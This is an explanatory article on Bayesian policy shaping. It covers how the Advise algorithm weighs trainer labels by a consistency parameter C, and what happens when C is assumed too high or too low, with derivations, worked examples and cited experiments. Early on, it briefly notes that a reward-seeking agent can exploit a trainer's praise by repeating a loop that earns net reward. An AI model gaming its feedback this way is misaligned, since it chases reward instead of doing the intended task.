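# Wrong and Learned Consistency Parameters in Bayesian Policy Shaping

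## What is the consistency parameter in Bayesian policy shaping?

Bayesian policy shaping is a way of training a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error, with help from a trainer who watches it act and comments "right" or "wrong". The program uses each comment as evidence about which action is best, and weighs that evidence by the consistency parameter, C, which is the probability that a comment is correct. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach and its first algorithm, Advise, which needs a value for C before learning starts.

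### Rewards, Q-values and action probabilities

In each state, a reinforcement learner, or agent, picks one of several actions. It then moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number and may be negative. One of the test problems in the 2013 paper is a Pac-Man game on a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A state consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the pellets still uneaten. The actions are the four directions. The agent gains 10 points for a pellet and 500 for clearing the board, loses 500 if the ghost catches it, and loses 1 point every time step.

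A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward over the long run. Later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward by γ for every step of delay. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. Agents have to estimate Q-values, and the standard method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

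Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never discover that one of its low estimates was a mistake. Boltzmann exploration avoids this by turning Q-values into probabilities:

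P(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / (sum of e^(Q(s,b)/τ) over all actions b)

A high temperature τ makes the actions nearly equally likely, and a low one puts almost all the probability on the action with the highest Q-value. Suppose that in some state the Q-values of up, right, down and left are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and τ is 1.5. The agent then goes up with probability 52%, right with 27%, down with 14% and left with 7%. Probabilities like these, which come from reward alone, make up the agent's experience policy.

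Griffith and colleagues combined Advise with a different learner, Bayesian Q-learning. This method, from Dearden, Friedman and Russell's *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), replaces the single estimate of each Q-value with a probability distribution that reflects the agent's uncertainty. The agent can draw one sample from each action's distribution and take the action with the highest sample, which means it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best.

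### Labels as evidence about the policy

In Advise, the trainer may label any action "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes it. The consistency C is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy, which means "right" for an optimal action and "wrong" for any other. Griffith and colleagues describe a trainer who knows the correct label and a noisy channel that sometimes flips it. C therefore measures how accurate the labels are, not how confident the trainer feels.

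Trainers don't label every action, and the feedback likelihood L is the probability that they label a given one. Advise treats silence as no evidence, so its formulas don't include L, but L affects how quickly evidence builds up. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a net label count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Each time the agent takes the optimal action, that action's Δ rises on average by L(2C − 1), which is 0.3 when L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. The count for a suboptimal action falls by the same average amount each time the agent takes it.

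Most earlier methods converted the labels into extra reward, such as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". But nobody knows how many points a "right" should be worth when a win is worth 500. A reward-seeking agent can also exploit the trainer's praise. If a circular route earns more praise than criticism, the agent's best plan is to repeat it forever.

People do give praise in this pattern. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 online participants to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without stepping into the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Responses around a six-step loop that never reaches the house added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Most participants (92%) also expected a dog to prefer two scoldings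 followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they did not think that dogs ignore the future. In a second experiment, with one dog trained over eight game days, 24 of 37 participants still gave a net reward for the loop.

So praise makes more sense as a comment on an action than as a reward for it. However, only 17 of the 39 participants fell into a group that clearly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 tended to reward any step that kept the dog on the path, including steps away from the door. Advise assumes that "right" means the step was optimal, which does not hold for this kind of feedback.

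Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into reward. The labels came from a simulated trainer, a program that knows a good policy and gives labels with a chosen error rate. They scored each method by its gain over an agent without a trainer, on a scale where 1 is the largest reward possible. When every action received a correct label, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, a game about crossing a road between moving cars, while the best of the other methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, Advise led in Frogger, 0.22 to 0.09, but Action Biasing, one of the other methods, led in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13. Advise also had the true value of C in these comparisons, which is not directly available for a real trainer.

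Readers have disagreed about whether Advise avoids rewards. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values anyway. The reply, on NIPS's *Policy Shaping* review page, was that Δ is used only to estimate how likely an action is to be the right choice, and never mixes with the Q-values inside the learner. Of two later surveys, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists Advise under policy shaping, while *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) puts it under feedback as reward. The formula in the second survey gives the probability that an action is good, which fits policy shaping better than feedback as reward.

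### From labels to a feedback policy

The labels alone imply a set of probabilities over the actions, called the feedback policy. Deriving it requires only Bayes' rule and the assumption that each state has exactly one optimal action.

Let u(j) be the number of "right" labels on action j and v(j) the number of "wrong" ones, and consider the hypothesis that action a is the optimal one. Every label on a is then "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. For the other actions it is the reverse. If the labels are independent of each other once the optimal action is fixed, the probability of the whole collection is a product:

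P(labels | a is optimal) ∝ C^u(a) · (1−C)^v(a) · [product over all j ≠ a of (1−C)^u(j) · C^v(j)]

With no prior reason to favour any action, Bayes' rule makes the probability that a is optimal proportional to this expression. Now divide it by the product of (1−C)^u(j) · C^v(j) over all the actions, a included. That quantity is the same whichever action one is testing, so the division leaves the ratios between actions alone. Everything about the other actions cancels, and what remains is

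F(a) ∝ (C/(1−C))^(u(a) − v(a)) = (C/(1−C))^Δ(a)

where F is the feedback policy. Griffith and colleagues publish the result in a form that looks different:

F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) · (1−C)^(sum of Δ(j) over all other actions j)

The published form gives the same probabilities as weighting each action by (C/(1−C))^Δ(a). Multiplying and dividing the published form by (1−C)^Δ(a) gives (C/(1−C))^Δ(a) times (1−C) raised to the sum of all the net label counts in the state. That last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

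Taking logarithms shows what C does:

ln F(a) = Δ(a) · ln(C/(1−C)) + a constant

Each "right" label adds the label weight, ln(C/(1−C)), to the action's score, and each "wrong" label subtracts it. Advise has no other setting for how much to trust the trainer, and the weight does not depend on the size of the problem or the scale of the rewards.

| C | One "right" label multiplies the action's odds by | Label weight | Labels needed to lift one of four actions from 25% to at least 95% |
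|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 3 "wrong" |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 21 "right" |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 5 "right" |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 3 "right" |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 | 2 "right" |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 1 "right" |

Bayesian policy shaping assumes a single optimal action, so labeling one action "right" also counts as evidence against the others. With four equally likely actions, one such label at C = 0.8 raises the labeled action's probability from 25% to 57% and lowers each of the other three to 14%. Games often have several equally good moves, so Griffith and colleagues kept the assumption true in their test problems by subtracting 10 points from the reward of every extra optimal action.

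### Judging each action separately

The 2013 paper also contains a more cautious formula, for the case where any number of actions may be optimal. It asks of one action at a time whether that action is optimal or not, starts from even odds, and uses only the labels on that action:

G(a) = C^Δ(a) / (C^Δ(a) + (1−C)^Δ(a))

Griffith and colleagues did not use this version in their experiments. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used it with C set to 0.7 in a study with 26 human trainers, and Zhang and colleagues reproduce the same version. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses the single-optimum formula instead. The two formulas behave quite differently, so a reader who sees "the Advise formula" in the literature has to check which one it is.

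Under the single-optimum formula, the weight of a labelled action relative to an unlabelled one is x = (C/(1−C))^Δ(a). Under the separate formula, an unlabelled action has G = 0.5, so the relative weight is G(a)/0.5 = 2x/(1+x). When C is above one half, x grows without limit as "right" labels accumulate, but 2x/(1+x) stays below 2, so under the separate formula praise can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one. As "wrong" labels accumulate, the relative weight approaches zero under both formulas.

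Suppose an agent has no preference of its own among four actions, and a trainer has praised one of them a thousand times and never commented on the others. Under the separate formula, the agent still picks the praised action only 40% of the time. To pick it almost every time, the agent has to try the other actions and collect "wrong" labels for them. Under the single-optimum formula, a handful of labels would have been enough to make the agent pick the praised action almost every time.

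That speed is a drawback when two actions are equally good. Suppose both are optimal, but their net label counts are 5 and 3 because the agent tried one more often. At C = 0.8, the single-optimum formula gives the first action odds of 16 to 1 over the second. The separate formula gives them nearly equal probabilities, 0.999 and 0.985.

### Why the two policies multiply

The agent now has two opinions about each action, one from labels and one from reward. Advise multiplies them and rescales:

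P(a) ∝ F(a) · E(a)

where E is the experience policy. The justification comes from a technical note for astronomers. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, show that when two sets of data each give a probability for the same hypothesis, the probability given both is proportional to the product of the two, divided by the prior probability. If the prior is the same for every action, as Advise assumes, the division changes nothing.

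The rule holds only if the two sets of data are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one set gives no further information about the other. Bailer-Jones and Smith give the example of two students who sit different exams on a Monday morning. Both are rugby fans, and there may have been a late match the night before. One student's bad result suggests that there was a match, and so gives a reason to expect a bad result from the other, but only to someone who doesn't already know about the match.

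Advise requires that, given which action is optimal, the trainer's labels carry no further information about the rewards the agent happened to receive. A trainer who judges moves from a sound knowledge of the game comes close to meeting this requirement. But if the trainer calls a move "wrong" because the ghost then turned the unlucky way, the product counts the same bad luck twice, once as a lost 500 points and once as a label.

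Plain multiplication gives an unreliable source little weight, because such a source produces nearly equal probabilities for all the actions, and multiplying by nearly equal numbers has almost no effect. The reply published by NIPS gives this explanation in response to the reviewer's further concern that both sources would count equally even when one is unreliable. The explanation requires each policy to reflect its own uncertainty accurately, and the experience policy does so only roughly. Griffith and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Bayesian Q-learning shrank too quickly, and they tuned an extra exploration parameter by hand to slow this down.

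With Boltzmann exploration, the balance between labels and Q-values depends on the temperature τ. Under the single-optimum formula, the logarithm of the combined probability is Q(s,a)/τ plus Δ(a) times the label weight ln(C/(1−C)), plus a constant. One label therefore offsets a gap of τ · ln(C/(1−C)) between two Q-values, or about 2.1 points at τ = 1.5 and C = 0.8. In a game where a win is worth 500 points, learned Q-values can soon differ by much more, and the labels then matter mostly early in training.

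### A worked example

This example uses the earlier state, with Q-values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and sets C to 0.8. The trainer has called "up" wrong once and "right" correct twice, has never labeled "down", and has given "left" one label of each kind. The net label counts are −1, 2, 0 and 0.

Under the single-optimum formula, the relative weights are 4^(−1) = 0.25, 4² = 16, 1 and 1. They sum to 18.25, so moving right gets a probability of 16/18.25, or 87.7%. The published form gives raw values of 0.05, 3.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The value for moving right, for example, is 0.8² · 0.2^(−1) = 3.2. Dividing the raw values by their sum, 3.65, gives the same probabilities as before. Under the separate formula, the four values are 0.2, 0.94, 0.5 and 0.5.

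| Action | Experience policy | Δ | Feedback policy, single optimum | Combined, single optimum | Feedback policy, separate (rescaled) | Combined, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 52.3% | −1 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 22.7% |
| Right | 26.8% | +2 | 87.7% | 92.7% | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Down | 13.8% | 0 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Left | 7.1% | 0 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 7.7% |

Three informative labels overturn the agent's preference for going up in both versions, but only the single-optimum formula makes the agent nearly certain about going right. The feedback policy gives "down" and "left" the same probability, although one has no labels and the other has two contradictory ones, because it uses only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative labels.

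### What the value of C means

At C = 0.5, the trainer's labels are no more accurate than coin tosses, so their weight is zero. The feedback policy is flat, and the agent learns from reward alone. As C approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, and a single label nearly determines whether the feedback policy treats an action as good. At exactly 1, a single "wrong" label would rule out an action permanently, even if the trainer later praised it. This is one reason to keep C strictly between 0 and 1, as Griffith and colleagues do.

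When C is below one half, the weight is negative, so a "right" label counts against the action it describes. A trainer with C = 0.2 is wrong four times in five, but an agent that knows this can reverse every label and get the same result as it would with a trainer whose C is 0.8. Yamagata and colleagues likewise note that a trainer who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, provided that the agent knows the trainer's consistency.

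The method's weak point is that Advise treats the value it is given, the assumed consistency Ĉ, as the true C. Griffith and colleagues tried a few wrong values in simulation and doubted that any fixed value would work for real people. They called estimating Ĉ while the trainer and the agent interact "a primary direction for future work". *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) presents a method that treats C as unknown and estimates it for several trainers at once as the labels come in.

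## What happens when the assumed value is too high or too low?

When the assumed consistency Ĉ is too high, the agent changes its beliefs too much after each label, so a single mistaken label can make it abandon a good action. When Ĉ is too low, the agent changes its beliefs too little, which mostly wastes the trainer's effort. However, in the experiment that Griffith and colleagues ran on this question, the agent that overestimated consistency learned fastest.

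### How a wrong value rescales the evidence

Each "right" label should add ln(C/(1−C)) to an action's score. An agent that assumes Ĉ adds ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)) instead, so all its label evidence is off by the same factor:

ρ = ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)) / ln(C/(1−C))

The agent computes the correct feedback policy raised to the power ρ and rescaled to sum to 1. With ρ = 2, the agent treats every label as if the trainer had given it twice.

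The table shows ρ for a trainer whose true C is 0.8. The last column gives the probability remaining on the best of four otherwise equal actions after the trainer mistakenly calls it "wrong" once. Both columns are calculations from the single-optimum formula, not measurements.

| Ĉ | Ratio of assumed to true label weight (ρ) | Best action's probability after one mistaken "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 1 in 4.7 |
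| 0.70 | 0.61 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 1 in 58 |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 1 in 298 |
| 1.00 | unbounded | 0 |

In the earlier worked example, the Q-values favoured going up and the labels favoured going right. With Ĉ = 0.8, the agent went right with probability 93%. With the same labels, that probability rises to 99.8% at Ĉ = 0.95 and falls to 39% at Ĉ = 0.55, where going up remains slightly more likely at 41%.

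When Ĉ and C are both above 0.5 or both below it, ρ is positive, and the labels support the same action as they would with the correct value, only more or less strongly. If C is 0.2 and Ĉ is 0.8, however, ρ is −1, and the agent treats every label as evidence for the opposite of what it actually supports.

When C = 0.5, the trainer's labels are random, so the true label weight is zero and the ratio is undefined. With any Ĉ other than 0.5, the agent treats this noise as evidence. After 100 such labels on one action, the net count is typically about 10 away from zero. At Ĉ = 0.8, a net count of 10 multiplies the action's odds by 4^10, or about a million, so the agent becomes almost certain about the action even though the labels carry no information about it.

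### Why one mistake can last

Suppose an agent has four actions that look equally good, and the trainer calls the best one "wrong" by mistake. The best action now has a weight of (1−Ĉ)/Ĉ against 1 for each of the others, so the agent takes it with probability

1 / (1 + 3 · Ĉ/(1−Ĉ))

At the correct value of 0.8, this probability is 1/13, which is a reasonable response to the label because most of the actions this trainer calls "wrong" really are wrong. The probability falls to 1/58 at an assumed value of 0.95 and to 1/298 at 0.99.

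A low probability of taking the best action does harm because the agent learns about an action's reward mainly by taking it, so it rarely receives the reward that would reveal the mistake. If no further labels arrive and the Q-values don't change, the agent visits the state 13 times on average before it tries the best action again at Ĉ = 0.8, and 298 times at Ĉ = 0.99.

Under the formula that evaluates each action separately, the probabilities are 1 in 8.5 for Ĉ = 0.8, 1 in 31 for Ĉ = 0.95 and 1 in 151 for Ĉ = 0.99. The damage is roughly half as large but grows in the same way.

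*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on robot learning, suggests that policy shaping in general may hinder the learning of robust policies by reducing exploration. This is its authors' belief rather than a measured result. The calculation above shows one way this could happen, and overestimating C would make the problem worse.

### When experience can override the labels

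An agent can recover from a mistaken label without the trainer's help if its Q-values separate the actions clearly enough. With Boltzmann exploration at τ = 1.5, one label can offset a Q-value gap of 2.1 points at Ĉ = 0.8, 4.4 points at 0.95 and 6.9 points at 0.99. Even 6.9 points is small on Pac-Man's scoring scale, so experience can outweigh a few bad labels even when the agent trusts them too much.

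But the agent needs estimates that reflect the gap. It can get them by trying the underrated action, which it now does rarely, or by learning that the actions it prefers are bad. If those actions lead Pac-Man into the ghost, their Q-values drop quickly and the neglected action begins to look better by comparison. The error is harder to correct when the preferred action is good but not the best. If the agent has learned that going left is worth 300 points, and its estimate for going up is still near zero although the true value is 350, the results of going left will not show it that going up is better.

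Labels have the most influence early in training, when there are few of them to average out a mistake. If the programmer lowers τ during training, any fixed gap between Q-values eventually outweighs a fixed number of labels. If τ stays constant and the trainer keeps labelling, the net counts keep growing and the labels eventually dominate, whatever the Q-values are.

If Ĉ is below 1, a finite set of labels never reduces an action's probability to exactly zero, so an agent with enough time will try every action again. An overestimate therefore usually delays learning rather than causing permanent failure, although 300 episodes may be too few to show the difference.

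### When further labels repair the damage

Griffith and colleagues point out that a trainer whose C differs from 0.5 will, given enough time, supply enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1. For this to happen, Ĉ only has to be on the same side of 0.5 as C. As labels accumulate, the gap between the best action's net count and the others' grows. Ĉ sets the number that multiplies this gap, so whether that number is 0.14 or 3.3 affects how fast the agent becomes certain but doesn't change which action it settles on.

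Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for programs that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Their theorem covers people who choose actions with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. A program that assumes the wrong β infers Q-values that are off by a positive constant factor, so with unlimited data it still ranks all policies correctly. Their longer 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restates the result. The guarantee doesn't cover small amounts of data, and the ranking can be wrong if the model of the person has other errors.

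In Advise, the trainer also labels whatever the agent does, so new labels can correct earlier mistakes in a way that passive data cannot. For example, suppose Ĉ is so close to 1 that the agent always takes the action with the highest net count. The trainer has mistakenly given the best of four actions a count of −1, and the other three are at zero. The agent takes those three, and the trainer mostly labels them "wrong". Each of their counts has to fall to −1 before the best action ties with them. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, a count falls by 0.3 per try on average, so the tie takes about ten visits to the state.

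With L = 0.01, correcting the mistake takes about 500 visits. The error in Ĉ is the same in both cases, but the mistake lasts fifty times as long when the trainer rarely comments. Overestimating C is therefore most dangerous when labels are scarce.

If Ĉ is on the opposite side of one half from the true value, the agent updates its policy in the wrong direction. When it takes a bad action, the unreliable trainer usually labels the action "right", and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, so more labels make the policy worse.

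The repair also depends on the labels being independent. A trainer who misunderstands a move will repeat the same mistake every time the agent makes it, so the thousandth label adds little to the first. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) gives some evidence that more advice can't make up for poor advice. In its simulations, one trained agent advised another. More frequent advice had little effect on the collected reward, while more consistent advice improved it a lot. When consistency was poor, more advice tended to reduce the reward slightly.

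### What a wrong value costs per label

The log score puts both kinds of error on one scale. It is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the action that is in fact best, so an agent loses a great deal when it is confident and wrong. Take a state with two actions, no prior preference between them, and one label. The agent gives probability Ĉ to the action that the label favours, and the label is correct with probability C. Compared with an agent that knows C, the expected loss is

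C · ln(C/Ĉ) + (1−C) · ln((1−C)/(1−Ĉ))

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The table gives the loss at C = 0.8 for one label and for five independent labels. These are calculations, not experimental results.

| Ĉ | Loss with one label (nats) | Loss with five labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (labels read backwards) | 0.83 | 4.16 |
| 0.50 (labels ignored) | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
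| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |

With one label, an agent loses about 0.14 nats whether it assumes Ĉ = 0.55 or Ĉ = 0.95. At Ĉ = 0.99 it loses 0.43 nats, more than twice the 0.19 it would lose by ignoring the label. The two losses are equal at about Ĉ = 0.964, and an agent that assumes a higher value would do better, by this measure, without the trainer.

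An underestimate that stays above 0.5 can lose at most the benefit of the labels, because at worst the agent ignores them. This holds for any number of independent labels and any number of actions, since the expected log score rises steadily as the assumed weight increases from zero to its true value. Beyond the true value, the score falls without limit as Ĉ approaches 1.

With five labels (the second column), however, the overestimate of 0.99 does less harm than the underestimate of 0.55. The majority of five labels is usually correct, so an overconfident agent is usually confident in the right action, while an agent that assumes 0.55 still hesitates despite having enough evidence. Overestimates are therefore worse in the worst case, but not necessarily on average once a state has collected several labels.

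The log score measures beliefs, though, and an agent's reward depends on its actions. An agent that always takes the action it considers best will make the same choice whether it is 80% or 99% sure that action is best.

### The 2013 experiment with inaccurate estimates

Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values in both of their small games, the 5 × 5 Pac-Man and a 4 × 4 version of Frogger with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated trainer labelled half of the agent's actions (L = 0.5) and was correct 80% of the time (C = 0.8). The agent assumed a consistency of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. For each value, they averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes.

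The underestimate did worst in both games. With Ĉ = 0.55, the learning curves looked much like those of an agent without a trainer, as expected from the ratio of 0.14, at which seven labels carry about as much weight as one should. The overestimate did best. An agent that assumed the trainer was infallible learned faster than one that knew the true error rate.

Griffith and colleagues limited this finding to "these particular domains and case of feedback quality". They warned that overestimating C can in general lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are very infrequent, but still recommended setting Ĉ to the closest overestimate of the true value.

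That advice probably came from a reviewer. In the public reviews of the paper by Griffith and colleagues, one reviewer commented on a sentence near the end of the experiments that it is "probably best to take the closest overestimate of C (i.e., err upward)". Griffith and colleagues replied that they had adopted the reviewers' minor text suggestions. In a shorter version of the paper, they describe the same experiment but say only that the overestimate "slightly boosted" learning, and they recommend a value as close to the true C as possible. This may have been the original wording. Either way, the stronger recommendation does not appear to be based on an additional experiment.

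The same reviewer asked for tests in which the trainer labels fewer than 1% of actions. Those tests would have been the hardest for the advice to err upward, but the published experiment on inaccurate estimates used only L = 0.5. The warning about infrequent labels therefore rests on reasoning rather than experiment, although the recovery times calculated above support it.

Another reviewer praised Advise because its single parameter did not seem very sensitive. Three values, all above one half, are weak evidence for that. In later experiments with Ĉ fixed at 0.8, performance suffered when the true C was different, an impact Yamagata and colleagues call "severe". Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got their best result when the two values matched.

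### Why the overestimate learned fastest

At Ĉ = 1.0, the experimental result was the opposite of the disaster one might expect from the log-score table. This is because Advise draws each action at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so an agent that is 80% sure of an action takes it only about 80% of the time.

After one label in a two-action state, the chance that the agent takes the better action is

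C · Ĉ + (1−C) · (1−Ĉ)

The probability that the agent takes the better action increases with the assumed consistency Ĉ whenever the true consistency C is above one half. If C is 0.8, an agent that assumes the correct value takes the better action 68% of the time, because it sometimes acts against a correct label. An agent that obeys every label has less accurate beliefs, but it takes the better action 80% of the time.

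| Ĉ | Takes the better action after one label | After five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 53% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 93% |
| Approaching 1 | 80% | 94% |

These percentages, also calculated for C = 0.8 and two actions that otherwise look equal, rank the three values from the 2013 experiment in the order that Griffith and colleagues observed. As Ĉ approaches 1, the rule becomes "take the action with the highest net count", and experience only breaks ties. The majority of five independent labels at C = 0.8 is correct 94% of the time, so this rule works well in a state that has received several labels. With the true value, the agent keeps trying other actions in proportion to its remaining doubt. In these games the labels alone were usually enough to identify the best action, and the extra exploration mostly lowered the score.

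At Ĉ = 1, Bayes' rule discards an action forever after one "wrong". Griffith and colleagues' program can hardly have done this, because the trainer in the experiment would mistakenly call the best action "wrong" one time in ten, and the agent would soon have had no actions left. The good result makes sense if the program behaved as the formula does when Ĉ is very close to 1, where later praise can cancel earlier criticism.

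Frequent labels also helped. At L = 0.5 the trainer comments on half of the agent's actions, so an agent that follows a bad label soon receives feedback on the mistake. The grids are also small, so the agent probably returns to the same states many times within 300 episodes. With thousands of states and a trainer who comments once in a hundred steps, most states would have one label or none. The agent would then obey single labels, one in five of which is wrong, and wait a long time for another.

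Another experiment in the 2013 paper shows the effect of trusting a worse trainer too much, although it uses a different method, Action Biasing. This method adds a reward for each label to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. In Pac-Man, an agent using a reward of 1,000 per label beat the agent without a trainer when L was 0.5 and C was 0.8. When the trainer labelled everything but was correct only 55% of the time, the same setting made the agent learn far worse than the one without a trainer. Griffith and colleagues didn't test an overestimated Ĉ with this weaker trainer. A majority of five labels at C = 0.55 is correct only 59% of the time, so there would be much less reason to follow it.

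This qualifies Griffith and colleagues' claim that Advise's Ĉ depends only on the trainer's true consistency and not on the size of the problem, whereas the other methods need new settings for each game. They tested this in a larger Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, where Advise still outperformed the agent without a trainer and the other methods had almost no effect. The claim is correct if the goal is accurate beliefs. But in the small games, the agent didn't learn fastest with the true value, and how far Ĉ should exceed C for fast learning depends on how many labels each state receives, which usually changes with the size of the problem.

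### Opposite advice from reward learning

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend the opposite in a neighbouring field. Without a good estimate, "one should err on the side of underestimation". Their programs have no reward of their own, so they infer one from human feedback and then plan to maximize it.

β is the rationality parameter in Skalse and Abate's theorem. If a person compares two routes whose total rewards differ by d, the log-odds that they pick the better route are β · d. In Advise, the label weight plays the same role as β · d. Assuming β̂ instead of β multiplies the evidence from every comparison by β̂/β. Unlike C, β makes mistakes rarer as d grows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists an alternative closer to C, in which the error probability is the same for every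 question.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with different values of β on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles. A program used five pieces of feedback to estimate the reward for each of four colours. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. One version of the program always assumed β̂ = 1, a common default. Another estimated β̂ beforehand from feedback on known rewards, and a third was given the true value. The first version did far worse than the other two when the simulated people were much noisier than β̂ = 1 implies, but it earned about as much reward as the others when people were more reliable than that.

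Three short proofs in the paper account for this asymmetry:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among the best explanations of the feedback for every β̂. An underestimate therefore doesn't rule out the right answer.
- As β̂ rises, the program concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions, whether or not the feedback deserves that confidence.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as β̂ rises. The corresponding fall in Advise is from 1/13 to 1/298 after one mistaken "wrong", which is also exponential in the label weight.

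Ghosal and colleagues also tested simulated people whose mistakes follow a pattern, such as shortsighted people who neglect later rewards. When the demonstrations were shortsighted, lowering the assumed β̂ from 1 to 0.5 brought the default program's performance closer to that of the programs with better information, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. When the simulated people were both shortsighted and overly attracted to extreme rewards, the default program had a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. Fitting β̂ reduced this to 0.11, even though no value of β describes such people correctly.

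The amount of feedback partly explains why one group advises aiming high and the other aiming low. In these experiments, the program has to infer a whole reward function from five answers, then commits to the result and gets no further feedback on its behaviour. The simulated trainer in the 2013 experiment, by contrast, kept labelling half the agent's actions for 300 episodes.

Part of the difference comes from how the two programs act on their beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues' program computes the average reward function under its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It makes no random choices that a higher β̂ could remove, and it can pick the right route even when it is quite unsure. Advise turns doubt directly into random actions, so underestimating C immediately reduces its reward. An agent that used Advise's probabilities but always took the most likely action would lose most of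 the advantage that Griffith and colleagues found from overestimating C.

Underestimating β can also cause problems in reward learning. Ghosal and colleagues found that it made the inferred reward values less accurate, even when the resulting behaviour was just as good. It also made learning worse when the program selected its own questions. In one test, people were very reliable at comparisons and very poor at demonstrations, but the program used β̂ = 1 for both. This value was too low for comparisons, so the program requested too few of them. Correcting the value used to select questions made a large difference.

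In their small study with real people, seven participants each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with time pressure and slippery controls. Fitting β̂ improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants made few mistakes. This is consistent with the asymmetry in the simulations, but seven people are too few to establish it.

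### Newer tests

More recent work on training language models from human preferences also addresses this problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods still use one fixed β for all feedback, and proposes giving less weight to comparisons in which a bias probably influenced the person. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests overestimates directly by adding a random amount, up to 1, 2 or 3, to each teacher's β, and the method's performance remained stable. However, the experiment used the inflated values only to choose which conversations to ask about and which teachers to ask. An error there makes the questions less useful, but it doesn't make the program too confident in a wrong answer, which is the main danger in Advise.

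Underestimating reliability is not safe in every method. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The modified version assumes that a fraction ε of the preferences are flipped, so ε corresponds almost exactly to 1−Ĉ. Assuming more errors makes each label count for less in Advise, but it makes each preference count for more in robust DPO. This is because flipped preferences shrink the average signal by a factor of 1−2ε, and robust DPO scales the signal back up to compensate.

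The correction adds ε/(1−2ε) to the strength of every ordinary DPO update, where ε is the assumed error rate. That is 0.33 when ε is 0.2 and 2 when ε is 0.4. According to the paper, the method therefore moves faster in the right direction on average, but it also takes larger steps in the wrong direction whenever a preference is flipped. If the true error rate is much lower than ε, the correction overshoots. With no flipped preferences and an assumed ε of 0.2, the expected training objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers, however wide the gap already is.

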